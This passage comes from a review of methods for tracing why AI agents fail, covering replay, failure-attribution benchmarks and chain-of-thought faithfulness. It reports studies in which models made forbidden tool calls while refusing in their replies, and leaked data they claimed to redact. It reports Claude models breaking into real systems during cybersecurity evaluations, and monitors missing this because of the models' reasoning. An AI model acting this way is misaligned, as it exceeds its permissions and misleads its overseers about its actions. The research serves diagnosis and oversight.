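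Chen and colleagues' categories also leave out ordinary mistakes. An overpriced booking doesn't serve the user's task, but it isn't a harmful act, an attack-induced act or a refusal either. The benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about the kind of error in the flight example. Liu and colleagues come closer with their questions about how failures spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models they asked to read the traces, found the labelled source for 60% of all questions but only 22% of those about failures.

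### Whose probabilities?

Qian and colleagues could compute their scores because their agent ran on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone can download. Many agents run on hosted models, and their hosts may not provide the necessary probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty. OpenAI offers log-probabilities with a model's messages, but users in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reported that its reasoning models did not return them. The method also needs the probability of one fixed action, even in contexts where the model would probably do something else, so probabilities for only what the model writes aren't enough.

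When a model reasons before it acts, the probability of the booking depends on what it writes in its reasoning, which the developer may not be able to see. If the trace includes it, the last line of the reasoning will often state the action. That line could get much of the credit, but the developer would learn only that the agent booked the flight because it had just decided to.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, another model's can be used instead. Liu and colleagues did this for runs by GPT-4.1, using three small open models as stand-ins. Depending on the stand-in, leave-one-out ranked the labelled source first for 32% to 45% of the questions, and temporal gain did so for 0.1% to 26%. The lowest figure is one correct answer in 1,041, while random guessing among the roughly 40 candidates would have produced more than 20 correct answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because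 neither method received the question it was supposed to answer.

Liu and colleagues propose a method that does use the question. It compares the recorded action with an alternative that leaves out the disputed part, such as going ahead without committing to a particular value. It then calculates how sensitive the small model's preference between the two is to each earlier word, and gives extra weight to words related to the question. In the flight example, one could compare booking with waiting until the price limit had been checked, which should make the note count for more and the flight number for less.

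This method ranked the right source first more often than leave-one-out did with two of the stand-ins (57% against 32%, and 54% against 34%), but less often with the third (38% against 45%). A system that combined all three stand-ins and used a fourth model to settle disagreements reached 64%. Repeated information caused errors here too. On questions about where a value came from, 73% of the system's wrong answers pointed to a later step that mentioned the same information. In one run, a customer's ZIP code first appeared in an old order, but the system named the step where the agent copied it into another order.

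One experiment used runs by Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, so the stand-ins could be compared with the agent's own probabilities. Some stand-ins matched the labels better than Qwen3.5-9B did, even though they predicted its actions poorly. Auditors can therefore use a small, cheap model to search a long trace. But if the scores showed what had influenced the agent, its own probabilities should be the best guide. A stand-in that does better is probably finding text that a reader would consider relevant, whether or not the agent relied on it. Liu and colleagues distinguish the history they recover from the causes inside the acting model. Showing that the "$60 more" influenced this agent would still require changing the note.

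## Which step decided the outcome?

Every test that changes a step, such as the note, needs a new run. To avoid these extra runs, researchers first gave a language model the trace of a failed run and asked it to name the step that caused the failure, a task they call failure attribution. Most of this work concerns teams of agents, in which an orchestrator plans the task and sends instructions to other agents that browse the web, read files or run code.

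### Asking a model to read the trace

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by such teams. Three annotators each spent 23 to 31 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. The labelled step is the "decisive error", the earliest step at which the correct action would have made the run succeed. The best model found it in about 14% of runs, a figure Shah cites as a reason to distrust such judgements. TRAIL (2025), the collection of labelled traces that Vineis and colleagues used, sorts errors into reasoning, planning and execution. Ma, Zhang and colleagues report in *DoVer* (2025) that even strong long-context models struggled to debug TRAIL's traces.

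Later studies report higher accuracy, partly because they gave the model more to read. The Who&When traces contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that includes both the agents' inputs and their outputs. A model that could search the full traces named the right step in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs. It named the right agent more often, in 66% of runs with the full traces and 54% with only the outputs. Letting the model also rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%, a gain of six runs. In all these tests, the model had the correct answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy fell to 26%, or 28% with reruns.

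Early mistakes were the hardest to find. On runs by Magentic-One, a team with an orchestrator and a fixed set of specialists, the model found 52% of the decisive steps that came late in a run and only 8% of those that came early. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble for a long time, while a late mistake often has an error message or contradiction right next to it.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a list of rule violations along with the trace. A language model first writes rules that the run should follow, based on the tool definitions, any written policy and the steps so far. Code or another model then checks each step against the rules. In one run, a shop's agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, and the system wrote a rule that checked this count against the tool's response. The main drawback of the invariant in the flight example's explanation packet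 was that someone had to think of it in advance. A generated rule like the T-shirt one could catch the "$60 more" without that.

The table shows how often GPT-5 named the exact step, first with the trace alone and then with whichever version of AgentRx did best on those runs.

| Source of the failed runs | Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail tasks | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
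| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixture from two earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Flash, an agent system for cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |

The length of the run seems to matter more than the method. Runs on Flash have a median of three steps, so a random guess would often be right, and the best version on Flash used only a checklist of failure types, without the generated rules. The gains over the plain judge range from 2 to 13 percentage points. They are fairly cheap, since a version that writes all its rules at once costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. People needed at least 20 minutes per run on average.

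The violations can also lead the judge to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator acted as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agents at step 51, long after the real mistake.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, designed a method called SOAP for this problem. After an error, later steps have bad material to work with, so they can look worse than the error itself. SOAP uses an open-weight model to turn each step into a vector, a long list of numbers. From a collection of failed runs without step labels, it works out the main directions in which these vectors vary and selects a band of them. A step whose vector is weak in that band gets a high error score, S. SOAP then passes some of the later steps' scores back to the earlier steps they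 drew on:

final score of step i = S(i) + γ × B(i)

B(i) is an average of the later steps' scores, each weighted by the model's attention from that step to step i, and γ sets the size of the correction.

With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of Who&When runs by automatically assembled teams and 34.5% of runs by hand-built ones. The best competing method reached 39.7% and 21.8% with the same model. Passing scores back accounted for about 8 percentage points of the 47.6%. The test sets had only 63 and 29 runs, so the lead on the hand-built teams comes to about four runs. The method still uses some step labels, because the researchers used the labels on another fifth of the runs to choose γ, the band and which layers of the model to read.

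None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### Do people agree on the step?

An accuracy of 30% is hard to interpret if the labels themselves are debatable. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that helped cause the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of this disagreement reflects different ideas about how to do the task. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will count starting with code as a mistake, while another may find it acceptable.

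Models have a poor reputation because of benchmarks that accept only one answer, according to In and colleagues. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it flagged them, and compared this with a ranking based on the experts' marks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.44 for hand-built teams and 0.79 for automatically assembled ones, whose runs are shorter. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

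The models are clearly better than chance, but this doesn't show that the older benchmarks were unfair. The experts could mark any number of steps, so two might agree on the worst mistake and disagree only about minor ones. TraceElephant's annotators had to choose one step, and their agreement before discussion was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is far from perfect, but high enough to leave the models plenty of room to improve.

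Ma and colleagues provide better evidence that bad labels lower the scores. They reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label doubtful in 14. In nine of those 14, the agents had given up on one plan and tried another, so the run contained several separate failures. In seven of the 14, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 7% of the doubtful runs and 53% of the other 15. This difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because the reviewers noticed the labelling problem while comparing the labels with models' answers.

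The definitions differ too. AgentRx looks for the first failure from which the agents never recover. In one run, Who&When blames a step that the orchestrator then worked around, while AgentRx blames a later step that involved a made-up file path. TraceElephant looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Read literally, that definition picks the booking call in the flight example, because the agent could have corrected its note at any time before then. Who&When's definition picks the note. If the airline had a separate component for checking prices, TraceElephant would blame that component for missing the error. Each answer is sensible, but a developer would look at a different part of the system depending on which one they followed.

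### Redrawing one step

Rerunning the agent replaces the argument over labels with a measurement. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, treats a run as a causal model in which each action depends on the agent's state and each observation depends on the action before it. A developer changes one of these, and the agent makes every later decision afresh. The tool offers five interventions, each of which has a use in the flight example:

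- Redraw an action: let the agent write the note again from the same context.
- Force an action: make the note say "$130 more".
- Replace an observation: change the noon fare in the search results.
- Edit the history: delete the customer's limit from the context before step 3.
- Swap the model: let a different model take over from step 3.

A single rerun is weak evidence because a language model samples its words. The tool therefore runs the agent many times after each intervention and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

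Redrawing is the basic test of whether a step mattered, since it gives the agent no help and only lets it choose again. The tool keeps everything before the step as recorded, redraws the step, and lets the agent finish. The trouble is that redrawing an early step also redraws every later one. Here are some invented results for the flight, with 100 reruns from each step:

| Step redrawn | Reruns without an overpriced booking |
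|---|---|
| 1. Look up the booking | 30 |
| 2. Search for flights | 31 |
| 3. Write the note | 30 |
| 4. Call the booking tool | 2 |
| 5. Reply to the customer | 0 |

Resampling the lookup fixes as many runs as resampling the note, even though the lookup was correct. The agent looks up the same booking, finds the same flights, and then gets another chance to write the right figure in the note. So we can't tell which step contained the mistake from the size of the effect.

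Under Shah's "point-of-commitment" rule, the deciding step is the latest one whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the flight example, that step is the note. By step 4, the context already contains "$60 more" and the agent books almost every time, so retrying the booking call rarely changes the outcome. Someone looking for the harmful action would have blamed the booking call instead.

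The rule's result depends awkwardly on the number of reruns. Two rescues in 100 reruns at step 4 are too few to exclude an effect of zero, but the same 2% rate in 10,000 reruns would be enough, and the rule would then select the booking call. A developer could avoid this by ignoring effects below, say, 10 percentage points.

A more serious limitation is that redrawing only detects mistakes the agent sometimes avoids. If the agent wrote "$60 more" every time, no redraw would make the run succeed, and every step would have an effect of zero. Yet the mistakes an agent always makes are the ones a developer most needs to fix. Changing the note to "$130 more" would still expose the mistake, but someone would first have to suspect the note and know the right figure.

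### When it takes two mistakes

Testing steps one at a time also gives misleading results when a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose a more careful agent checks its figure before booking. It makes an overpriced booking only if the note is wrong and the check misses the error. Each step goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn, independently of the other, and in the recorded run both did. The chance of an overpriced booking depends on which steps the tool holds as recorded:

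| Steps held as recorded | Chance of an overpriced booking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Note only | 0.3 |
| Check only | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Together, the two recorded mistakes raise the chance of failure from 0.09 to 1, an increase of 0.91 to divide between them. Redrawing either step while holding the other fixed lowers the chance from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, more than 0.91, because each effect counts damage that required both mistakes.

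In practice, the tool redraws the note and then continues the run, which redraws the check too. The note's effect becomes 0.91 and the check's stays at 0.7, so the overcount is even larger. The point-of-commitment rule would select only the check, although the two mistakes were equally necessary.

Shapley values fix this by averaging over the orders in which the tool could hold the steps:

- If it holds the note first, the note adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21 and the check adds 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.
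- If it holds the check first, the check adds 0.21 and the note adds 0.7.

Each step's average is (0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455, and the two averages add up to 0.91. Shah simulated a run with these probabilities and a third, irrelevant step. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about zero for the third step.

The method also works when either mistake alone would be enough to cause failure, the case Hu and colleagues' formula could not handle. The chance of failure with neither mistake held fixed is then 0.51. The remaining 0.49 is divided equally, so each mistake has a Shapley value of 0.245.

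In another simulation, with three steps, the tool correctly identified the middle step as pivotal. Simulations like these are a sensible first test, because a method that fails even when the answer is known can't be trusted. But a simulated run with two or three steps and fixed probabilities is much simpler than a language model reading thousands of words of context. Shah's evidence shows that the calculation is right, but not how well it locates mistakes in real agents.

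### Responsible or only repairable?

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) tests whether replacing a step would have turned failure into success. A language model proposes three corrected versions of each step. The step's "causal responsibility score" is 1 if at least one version leads to success and 0 otherwise, and the system keeps the successful version with the smallest edit. On maths, programming, web-search and medical-browsing tasks, it repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

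According to the paper's description of its experiments, the system re-executed only the programming tasks, and for the others a model predicted whether the changed run would succeed. If so, 354 of the 555 repairs were only predicted to work. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two browsing benchmarks and put the precision at 91% and 86%, so the predictions there were usually right.

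A bigger problem is that the score, despite its name, measures whether correcting a step would repair the outcome. In the flight example, a correction to step 1 might add a reminder to compare any new fare with the one on the booking. That would probably prevent the overpriced booking, so step 1 would score 1 even though nothing was wrong with the lookup.

Luck can have the same effect. If plain reruns from step 1 succeed 30% of the time, three replacements that change nothing important have a 66% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.7³), provided the agent samples its later steps afresh. Shah's tool is less vulnerable to luck because it measures how often a change helps, while the score records only whether it ever did.

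The system also shows the correct answer to the model that writes the corrections, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered performance by 21 percentage points on the web-search benchmark, where the repair rate had been only 21.9%. If both figures refer to the same measure, almost no repairs worked without the answer. On those tasks, a step may score 1 mainly because its replacement contained a strong hint. The programming repairs are more convincing because they did slightly better without the answer.

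DoVer, the system by Ma and colleagues, tests a model's guess about which step caused a failure. The model reads the trace, picks a step, and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instructions at that point. The agents then continue from there in three separate runs. If at least two runs succeed, the guess counts as validated. If the agents carry out the change and still make little progress, it counts as refuted. If they fail to carry it out, the result is usually inconclusive.

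DoVer validated 35% of 63 changes to runs on easier tasks, refuted 24% and left 29% inconclusive, with partial progress in the rest. Of 171 changes on two harder sets, it validated 16%, refuted 18% and left 61% inconclusive. In one refuted case, the model had attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a file, but the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file again made no difference.

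In one inconclusive case, the change was an instruction for the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen instead. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could repair this run and two others. The missing tool was a cause of the failure, but it wasn't a step in the run, so a method that chooses among steps could not have identified it.

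Ma and colleagues also found that several different changes could each repair the same run, and concluded that the question of which single step was at fault often has no proper answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, saw a similar pattern in ordinary conversations. They replaced one of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's later messages. In 151 of 237 conversations that had gone badly, at least one such replacement improved the final answer, and in 100 of those, more than one did.

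Their study includes a rerun without the edit, a control that every repair experiment should have. On 40 conversations with one model, editing a reply improved the score by an average of 0.085 over a plain rerun, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 219 edits, 57 did better than the plain rerun, 127 did the same and 35 did worse. The edits have a real effect on average, but a second attempt alone also helps some of the time, and without the control that improvement would look like a successful repair.

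The same comparison would be useful for the flight. Suppose changing the note to "$130 more" prevents 98 of 100 overpriced bookings, while resampling it prevents 30. The correct figure then accounts for 68 of the prevented bookings, and the agent would have avoided the other 30 without it. This is good evidence that the booking depended on the note.

Replay can measure what an outcome depended on, but it doesn't settle who was responsible, because responsibility also depends on what each part of the system was supposed to do. If the "$60 more" came from the airline's own pricing instructions, forcing the right figure would prevent just as many bookings, but the fault would lie with the airline. TraceElephant's rule about checkers blames a component for failing at its assigned job, but none of the replay methods takes assigned jobs into account.

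### Runs that nobody can repeat

Even a rerun with no changes may not reproduce the original. Temperature 0 should make a model always choose its most likely next token, but hosted models can still give different outputs because tiny rounding differences depend on how the provider groups requests. Some recent models don't let users set the temperature. Shah's tool therefore reports how often a replay matches the recorded actions, without guaranteeing an exact copy. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed did replay exactly. Li and colleagues took 60 edits that had large effects and repeated them at temperature 0. Only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs.

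The number of reruns also grows quickly. Testing each of the flight's five steps 100 times takes 500 partial runs. A Shapley estimate with 20 orders and 50 reruns for each added step would take about 5,000 partial runs for the flight and about 30,000 for a run with 30 steps. Shah's tool lets the user cap the budget, but fewer reruns mean wider confidence intervals.

Preparing an agent for replay can lower its accuracy. Bonagiri and colleagues needed traces with clearly marked steps, and an agent that had to use this format solved 75.0% of the maths problems, compared with 88.1% for the same model reasoning freely. The repairs raised accuracy to 88.1%, so on those problems they only recovered the accuracy lost to the format.

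Rerunning steps is hardest when the agent's tools act on the world. Rerunning the flight example 100 times from step 3 would make about 70 overpriced bookings unless someone replaced the booking tool with a simulation. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave real side effects out of scope. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that nobody can unsend an email or undo a file deletion to try again, and they score steps from model probabilities instead. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank counterfactual replay as the strongest evidence about what an event contributed, but add that a text history can't restore hidden state or outside services that have since changed. For instance, the fares may have changed by the time anyone investigates the flight booking.

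Playing back recorded tool results works only when the agent repeats calls from the original run. If it searches for Saturday flights for the first time during a rerun, the recording contains no result to return. A developer would need a working copy of the airline's system as it was on the day of the original run, which may exist for a benchmark but rarely exists for a deployed agent.

A practical compromise is to have a judge pick a few suspicious steps and rerun only those, as DoVer does. This avoids most of the reruns, but it misses any decisive step the judge didn't pick.

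## Do an agent's stated reasons explain what it did?

Many agents write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before each tool call, and a good log records it. When nobody can rerun an agent, this text is often the best clue to why it acted. Reading it takes little effort, and it usually sounds sensible.

Suppose the airline's agent had written this before step 4: "The noon flight costs $60 more and the limit is $100, so I'll book it." That sentence explains the booking only if every link in this chain holds:

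real causes → written reasoning → stated decision → action

| Link | How it could fail for the flight | Can the trace alone show the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Real causes to written reasoning | The agent would have booked at any price, and the $60 made no difference | No |
| Written reasoning to stated decision | The agent writes that the flight costs $130 more and the limit is $100, then decides to book | Yes, if the log includes the reasoning |
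| Stated decision to action | The agent writes that it won't book, then calls the booking tool | Yes, if the log includes both |

The flight run passes both checks that a trace allows, because $60 is less than $100 and the agent did what it said it would do. The $60 figure was wrong, but the reasoning still explains the booking if that figure led the agent to book.

Some papers call that other kind of fault "unfaithful", which causes confusion. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a reasoning step faithful if the evidence available to the agent at the time supports it. By that definition, "$60 more" is unfaithful because the fares don't support it, but it could still be a faithful account of why the agent booked.

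Researchers have known since 2023 that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its answer. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) describes two early studies. Turpin and colleagues biased models' answers by adding irrelevant features to their prompts, and the models' explanations didn't mention those features. Lanham and colleagues shortened the reasoning, reworded it or put mistakes in it, and showed that conclusions about its faithfulness depend on how one measures it.

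### Deciding and acting in poker

Wang studied the two links that a trace can show, using agents that played Texas Hold'em poker against each other. Poker suits this because a program can estimate a hand's chance of winning, which gives a reference action for every decision.

Some of the agents reasoned freely, wrote their decision on a separate line in a fixed format, and then sent the action to the game. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the decision on that line contradicted the action 0.7% of the time. When a simple program instead guessed the decision from the free text by looking for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent rate was 26.4%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 1.8% and 22.0%.

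Most of the difference came from the program misreading the text. A player weighing options often mentions several of them ("I could call here, but raising is stronger"), and a program that takes the last matching phrase often picks the wrong one. The program also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. So when a study finds a large gap between what agents say and what they do, the gap may come from errors in the study's own software.

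The remedy is to have the agent state its decision in a fixed format, use code to compare the stated decision with the tool call, and report how many responses the code couldn't read. Without that last number, a low contradiction rate can be misleading. DeepSeek-Reasoner had a contradiction rate of 1.4%, but only 62% of its responses included the decision line.

The 0.7% figure also comes from an easy case. The decision line appears immediately before the action in the same response, so the agent has to do little more than copy a word. An agent that wrote its plan 20 steps earlier has many more chances to depart from it.

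To test whether decisions followed from the reasoning, Wang had agents write four labelled lines: their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. The pot odds are the chance of winning at which a call breaks even, or the cost of the call divided by the pot including that call. The rule was:

- fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds
- raise if it is more than 0.05 above them
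- otherwise call.

Haiku chose the reference action in 62.1% of 1,928 readable decisions. Of the 653 errors with all four lines complete, 38% began with a bad estimate of the chance of winning, 29% were on close decisions, and 33% came from misapplying the rule. In one error of the last kind, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning against pot odds of 16.7% and restated the rule, which required a raise. It called instead, thinking the hand had only "marginal strength".

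All but one of the 218 misapplications erred toward caution. When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Misapplied rules were a much smaller problem for DeepSeek-Reasoner, making up only 8% of its interpretable errors.

Wang's prompt supplied the rule word for word, so Haiku was copying a rule that it may not have accepted. Its remark about marginal strength could well have been the true reason for the call, so the call doesn't show that Haiku ignored its own reasons. The lean towards caution is also less surprising than it looks, because when the rule is to raise, the only way to break it is to do something more cautious.

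The same kind of check would work for the flight. If an agent wrote "$130 more", restated the $100 limit and decided to book anyway, code could catch the contradiction before the booking went through. If the agent instead wrote a paragraph that mentioned the customer's tight schedule and the lack of other flights, the contradiction would be harder to catch, because the reader would have to judge which consideration was supposed to take priority.

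### Refusing in words but not in actions

The poker agents stated their decisions before acting. Statements made after acting are much less reliable. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models access to simulated tools containing confidential records, such as patient data, and asked for information the models weren't allowed to retrieve. They counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call but refused the request in its final reply.

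With standing instructions that stressed safety, models refused in their reply but also made a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs, and every model did so at least once. The rate among refusals is more useful to someone who sees only the reply. With the safety instructions, the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. With instructions that encouraged tool use, it was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 79.3% (211 of 266) for GPT-5.2.

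Cartagena and Teixeira describe the models as refusing and acting at the same time, but they scored only the final reply, which comes after all the tool calls. They acknowledge that a model may have retrieved the records, seen what they were, and then declined to share them. In that case the refusal was a sincere decision about what to reveal, and the model kept to it. The tool call was still forbidden, though, and a reader of the reply would probably assume that the agent had never opened the records. The trace can correct this because it preserves the order of events, and "retrieved the records, then declined to share them" is a better explanation than either "refused" or "complied".

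Other cases are harder to excuse. In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "redacted" in place of personal details in its reply but included the actual details in its tool calls.

In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised in its reasoning that the prompt was manipulative, and resolved to follow good security practice. It then tried to read four sets of live credentials, on the grounds that the tools' access controls would stop anything improper. Here the reasoning does explain the action, but only if read to the end, because a reader who stopped at the resolution would have expected the model to leave the credentials alone.

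Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training mostly shapes what models write, while tool calls depend on a partly separate process. They present this as a hypothesis because their experiments measured only behaviour. Their results are also evidence against a strong version of it, since the safety instructions had a large effect on tool calls too, raising the share of GPT-5.2's runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%.

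### When does the agent make up its mind?

Checks of this kind can't show whether the written reasoning reflects the real causes, so researchers have to look inside the model or intervene. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did both with gpt-oss-20b, a model with downloadable weights. The agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text, and it saw the whole grid at every step. The study covered 200 runs totalling 3,194 steps.

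The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a model's internal activations. They tested them on situations that the probes hadn't seen in training:

| Fact | Probe accuracy before reasoning | Probe accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
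| The agent's position, to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |

One might expect reasoning to give the agent a clearer idea of where it is, but the probes recovered less afterwards. The agent's moves nevertheless fitted the recovered information better. Okcu and colleagues measure the fit with what they call the belief-action gap:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move the agent made

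Both expected values are averages over the situations that, according to the probes, the agent might be in. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Okcu and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning can make actions more consistent with what the model represents without making the representation more precise.

That is plausible, but the measurement is indirect. The researchers inferred how much the agent valued each position from its moves, separately for the two conditions. The agent had four moves to choose from, and the inferred values predicted 29% of its choices before reasoning and 45% after, so some of the fall in the gap may reflect a better fit. The drop in probe accuracy also doesn't prove that the model lost track of its position, because it may have finished using that information by the last few words before a move.

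The timing results are more useful to people who read traces. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model stated a choice in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

So a large part of the written reasoning came after the model's preference had settled. That text may have confirmed the choice, but it probably didn't produce it. But the settling point can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 90%, there was a 9% chance that its preference would change again.

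Changes in the agent's knowledge of the grid rarely explained changes in its preferred move. Okcu and colleagues asked the agent factual questions at different points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed in 682 cases, and the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of them. In three failures, the agent walked into a wall even though it could correctly report that the way was blocked. Three cases is a very small sample, and the questions may have brought out information that the agent hadn't used when it chose its move.

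The written reasoning still strongly influenced which move the model chose. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, it switched to the suggested one every time. At 95% or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6% of cases. Steering its activations towards a particular move worked no better than steering them in a random direction.

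This is good evidence that the text can affect what the model does. But a sentence that states the right answer outright influences a model much more than most of what it writes for itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much the original reasoning contributed.

For the flight, a probe could help determine whether the model still represented the $220 fare internally when it wrote "$60 more", which the trace doesn't show. If the probe found the fare, a developer could rule out that it had dropped out of the model's internal state, but still wouldn't know why the model didn't use it. Probing also requires access to the model's weights, so it can't be used on most commercial agents.

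### An investigation that changed its explanation

An investigation by Anthropic shows the danger of taking an agent's reasons at face value. The company gave several Claude models cybersecurity exercises and told them they had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, they did have access, and in four incidents they broke into real organisations' systems.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. The main evidence for this belief was that they repeatedly said so in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic revised this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude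 said it believed".

The new explanation is that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and that they recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The investigators reached this conclusion by reading the models' written reasoning, pausing the runs to question the models, and examining their internal activations. They also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there, which can show what an action depended on. The table gives the main results of the edits.

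| Model | What it wrote about its target | What the edits showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was part of a simulated internet | Signs that the internet was real made the model acknowledge the possibility much more often (88% instead of about 11% at one point), but it went ahead about as often |
| An internal research model | It was part of a replica, until the model recognised a real company and stopped | In reruns from that point, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped if the company's name was fictitious, and always did if its reasoning began by stating that the company was real |
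| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company but belonged to the exercise | More proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the rate of action against it from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction cut it to zero |

Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning was a fairly good guide to its behaviour. In its reasoning, the model assumed it had permission, and its behaviour did depend on permission. The assumption was poorly founded, since the model conceded every time it was asked who had granted permission that it had none.

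Claude Mythos 5's stated reason mattered much less than it appeared to. If the model had attacked because of its belief in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made an attack less likely. The belief did have some effect, because the model abandoned its planned route when a tool result included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of reruns.

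The investigators also showed the tool results from the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems, whereas the model's original reasoning had clearly treated about 1% as real. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about the situation kept it from doing so. Momentum may be one cause. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

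A different danger is that a single trace can make a lucky outcome look reassuring. In its trace, the internal research model seems to discover that its target is real and then stop. Reruns suggest that it stopped mostly by luck, which nobody could have learned from that trace alone.

It is unclear whether Claude Mythos 5 knew that its stated belief was unjustified. The investigators found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But it admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when told the answers were private, and in 13% otherwise. A tool that translates activations into sentences found signs that the environment was real at 19% of the steps where the model wrote that it was simulated. The tool's output can include fabricated details, so Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

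The experiments have other limits. Edited transcripts don't perfectly reproduce the original situation, and a model's earlier harmful steps were still in its context and may have encouraged it to continue. Language models graded most of the outputs. The search for a cause in the models' training was inconclusive. Anthropic was investigating its own products, although METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate separately.

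Perhaps most worrying, Anthropic found that its new language-model monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Any explanation that a language model writes from a trace could fail in the same way. The ledger of Vineis and colleagues is also somewhat vulnerable to this, since it counts the agent's own notes as internal evidence.

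### Reasoning that leaves no trace

All of these methods need written reasoning. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Subtracting one fare from another is easy by comparison, so an agent could go straight from the search results to the booking call without writing a note. The log would then be as ambiguous as one with the note missing, but better logging wouldn't help, because the agent never wrote the calculation down.

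Without the note, the fares and the limit would still show that the booking was too expensive. A developer with a working copy of the airline's system could also change the noon fare and rerun the agent. If it booked at $350 but declined at $700, price must have had some influence. But the developer would have no note to score or edit, and so couldn't test whether the reasoning led to the decision or the decision led to the action. The developer could ask the agent afterwards why it made the booking, but its answer might have little to do with what happened.

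A developer could require the agent to write down the old fare, the new fare and the difference before every booking. The agent might already have chosen the flight by then, in which case the figures wouldn't explain its choice. The developer could still check them against an invariant like the one in the explanation packet.
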